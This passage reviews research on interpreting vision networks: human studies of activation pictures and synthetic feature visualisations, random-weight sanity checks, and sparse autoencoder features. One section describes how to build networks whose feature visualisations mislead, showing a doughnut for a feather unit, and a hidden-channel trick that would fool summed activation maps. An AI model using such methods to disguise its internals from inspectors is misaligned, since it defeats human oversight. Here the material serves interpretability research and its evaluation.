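People scored 60% with no information about the channel, which matters as much as the small gain. They could guess that the channel responded to the main object, and a simple rule of choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%. Someone viewing a picture labelled "Goldfish" likewise expects the channel to respond to the fish before looking at any highlight. A patch that lands on the fish may therefore seem to confirm a theory about parts, even though the viewer already expected it there.

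This test is harsh in that the square covers 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so it often can't separate an eye from a head. People did well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were at or just above chance on most others. This difference is a reason to report a score for each channel rather than a general verdict on whether such pictures work.

### Larger and newer networks

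In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first task, in which people choose which of two images activates a unit more strongly, for nine networks. The networks included GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, a modern convolutional network and a vision transformer. The researchers tested 84 random units in each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No newer or larger network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%.

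Elimination makes small differences between networks in this study unreliable. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but Colin and colleagues point out that the vision transformer gained more over its own baseline, 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The conclusion that scale did not help is more reliable than any ranking of the networks.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, which are still very strong. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. People had learned what a unit's strongest images look like, but not how it responds in general. This fits the finding by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues that a channel's ten strongest responses can all fall on wheels while its weaker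 ones are scattered.

The study also found that units with a compact peak in their feature map were not reliably easier to understand. A small, bright patch makes an activation picture persuasive, but it does not seem to indicate that people will understand the unit better.

### Pictures from networks with random weights

If an untrained network produces much the same picture as a trained one, the picture is not evidence of anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, the pictures that attribution methods such as Grad-CAM produce. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checked whether the map changed. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

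Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, produced maps that hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. In maps from other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible even with many layers randomised. A person could easily mistake such a map for an explanation of the network's decision.

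The randomisation test needs changes before it can apply to raw activations. A feature map depends only on its own layer and the layers before it. If a researcher randomises VGG16 from the top down and looks at layer 8, the picture stays exactly the same until the randomisation reaches layer 8. This is not a flaw in the picture, since it doesn't describe the later layers. Once the randomisation reaches layer 8, the values will almost certainly change, so a change alone isn't evidence in the picture's favour either.

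*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports that the highlight often falls on the object even in an untrained ResNet-50. The suggested reason is that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and smooth regions are more likely to end up at zero as the signal passes through more layers. Untrained vision transformers were much worse at locating objects than trained ones.

A highlight on the goldfish is therefore weak evidence that a convolutional network has learned anything, let alone that it focuses on parts. The right test compares the share of the highlight that falls on fins in the trained network with the share in several copies with random weights. In the mosaic with a goldfish and a chain-link fence, a random network might well respond more strongly to the fence, which has texture everywhere.

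*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, found that whether a method passes their test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and the networks were trained so that only one of those objects determined the label. A second reply, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that the result also depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. A random-weight control for the Goldfish pictures should therefore use many mosaics and more than one way of drawing the weights.

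### Feature visualisations made to mislead

Synthetic images have a further weakness, which Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated by building networks that produce false ones. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The researchers combined a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image:

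$$
A=\max\big(0,\,F-k(1-E)\big)+\max\big(0,\,D-kE\big).
$$

Here $k$ is a very large number. The second term is zero for a photograph, so $A$ equals $F$, and the first term is zero for a synthetic image, so $A$ equals $D$. When the researchers applied this to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the synthetic images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

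Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary GoogLeNet, since few people would tamper with their own network. They compared the activity caused by photographs of a class with that caused by the synthetic image for the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in the last third.

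They also proved that the problem is general. Suppose a unit's response always lies between 0 and 1, and someone knows only which image gives 0 and which gives 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and without strong assumptions about the unit, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

This proof is about what synthetic images can guarantee, but people in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues call the images useful for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They recommend combining them with real examples, though they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

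This trick would not affect activation pictures, because they use real photographs, but a simpler one would. Someone could add a channel that responds very strongly to a fish's eye but has no weight in the class scores, like the rippled-water channel in the earlier made-up network. A picture made by summing the channels would highlight eyes, while Grad-CAM would give the channel no weight.

### Learning new features with sparse autoencoders

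The main response to channels with several meanings is to display patterns across channels instead of single channels. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have channels, and that each feature is a pattern across several channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns these patterns.

Let $x$ be the list of all channel values at one position in a layer. The autoencoder converts it to a longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$:

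$$
z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b .
$$

The function $\sigma$ enforces the zeros, for instance by keeping only the $K$ largest entries. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$. The entries of $z$ are the new features.

Suppose two channels have the values (5, 0) on a cat's face, (0, 5) on a wheel and (5, 5) on a car door. The first channel responds to cat faces and car doors, and the second to wheels and car doors. An autoencoder with three features, only one of which can be active at a time, can learn one feature for each pattern, so each feature has a single meaning. However, if a cat's face and a wheel were in the same cell and produced (5, 5), the car-door feature would wrongly activate.

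*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer's vectors for randomly sampled image patches. Each feature has a value at every patch, so a researcher can enlarge these values and overlay them on the image like any feature map. The uncertainty about position remains because the values come from the same cells. Some features also have no clear location, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images that activate these features most may not explain them.

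Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand such features in six vision transformers. They selected features by their importance for predictions on one random photograph from each of 559 broad categories. Participants saw nine photographs with heatmaps and a synthetic image, then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. A click scored 50 where the new photograph's heatmap had its average value and 100 at its peak.

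| Model | Training | Click score | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People can predict where many of these features respond, but their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a related task, in which people described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score. Models with more compact features scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this rests on only six models. The 2023 study found no such relation, though it compared individual units in a different task.

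Predicting where a feature responds does not establish that it corresponds to a part. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels for birds, such as the pattern of the breast or belly. They used one vector for each whole photograph, so they tested whether a feature detects an attribute, not where it responds. They scored each match with

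$$
F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},
$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 40 others. Its score is 0.60. If a second feature adds 30 of the missing photographs and ten false alarms, the two together score 0.75. Combinations of up to three features did indeed match the labels better than single features, so autoencoders can split one attribute over several features.

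Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Features from trained autoencoders tended to respond correctly, while those from untrained ones scored near zero. But simple classifiers trained on the same vectors using the labels matched those labels much better than the features did. In one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to a point but responded less reliably to the changes, so some of the additional matches were probably coincidences.

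This also casts doubt on a popular shortcut, the monosemanticity score. According to *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), it measures how similar the images that most activate a feature are to one another. Klotz and colleagues found that it barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports a clearer difference on medical scans, with scores of 0.356–0.714 for DINOv3 and 0.038–0.202 for a baseline with random weights. But BiomedParse, a second trained model, scored 0.036–0.394, which overlaps with the baseline.

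The main experiments in these two studies do not compare autoencoder features with the original channels, so they do not show whether the features match object parts better. To test this on goldfish, a researcher could train an autoencoder on the 512 channel values at each position in VGG16's last convolutional layer, then score both the channels and the features against outlines of fins, heads and tails. The comparison should use equal numbers of each, because 5,000 features are more likely than 512 channels to include one that matches a fin by chance.
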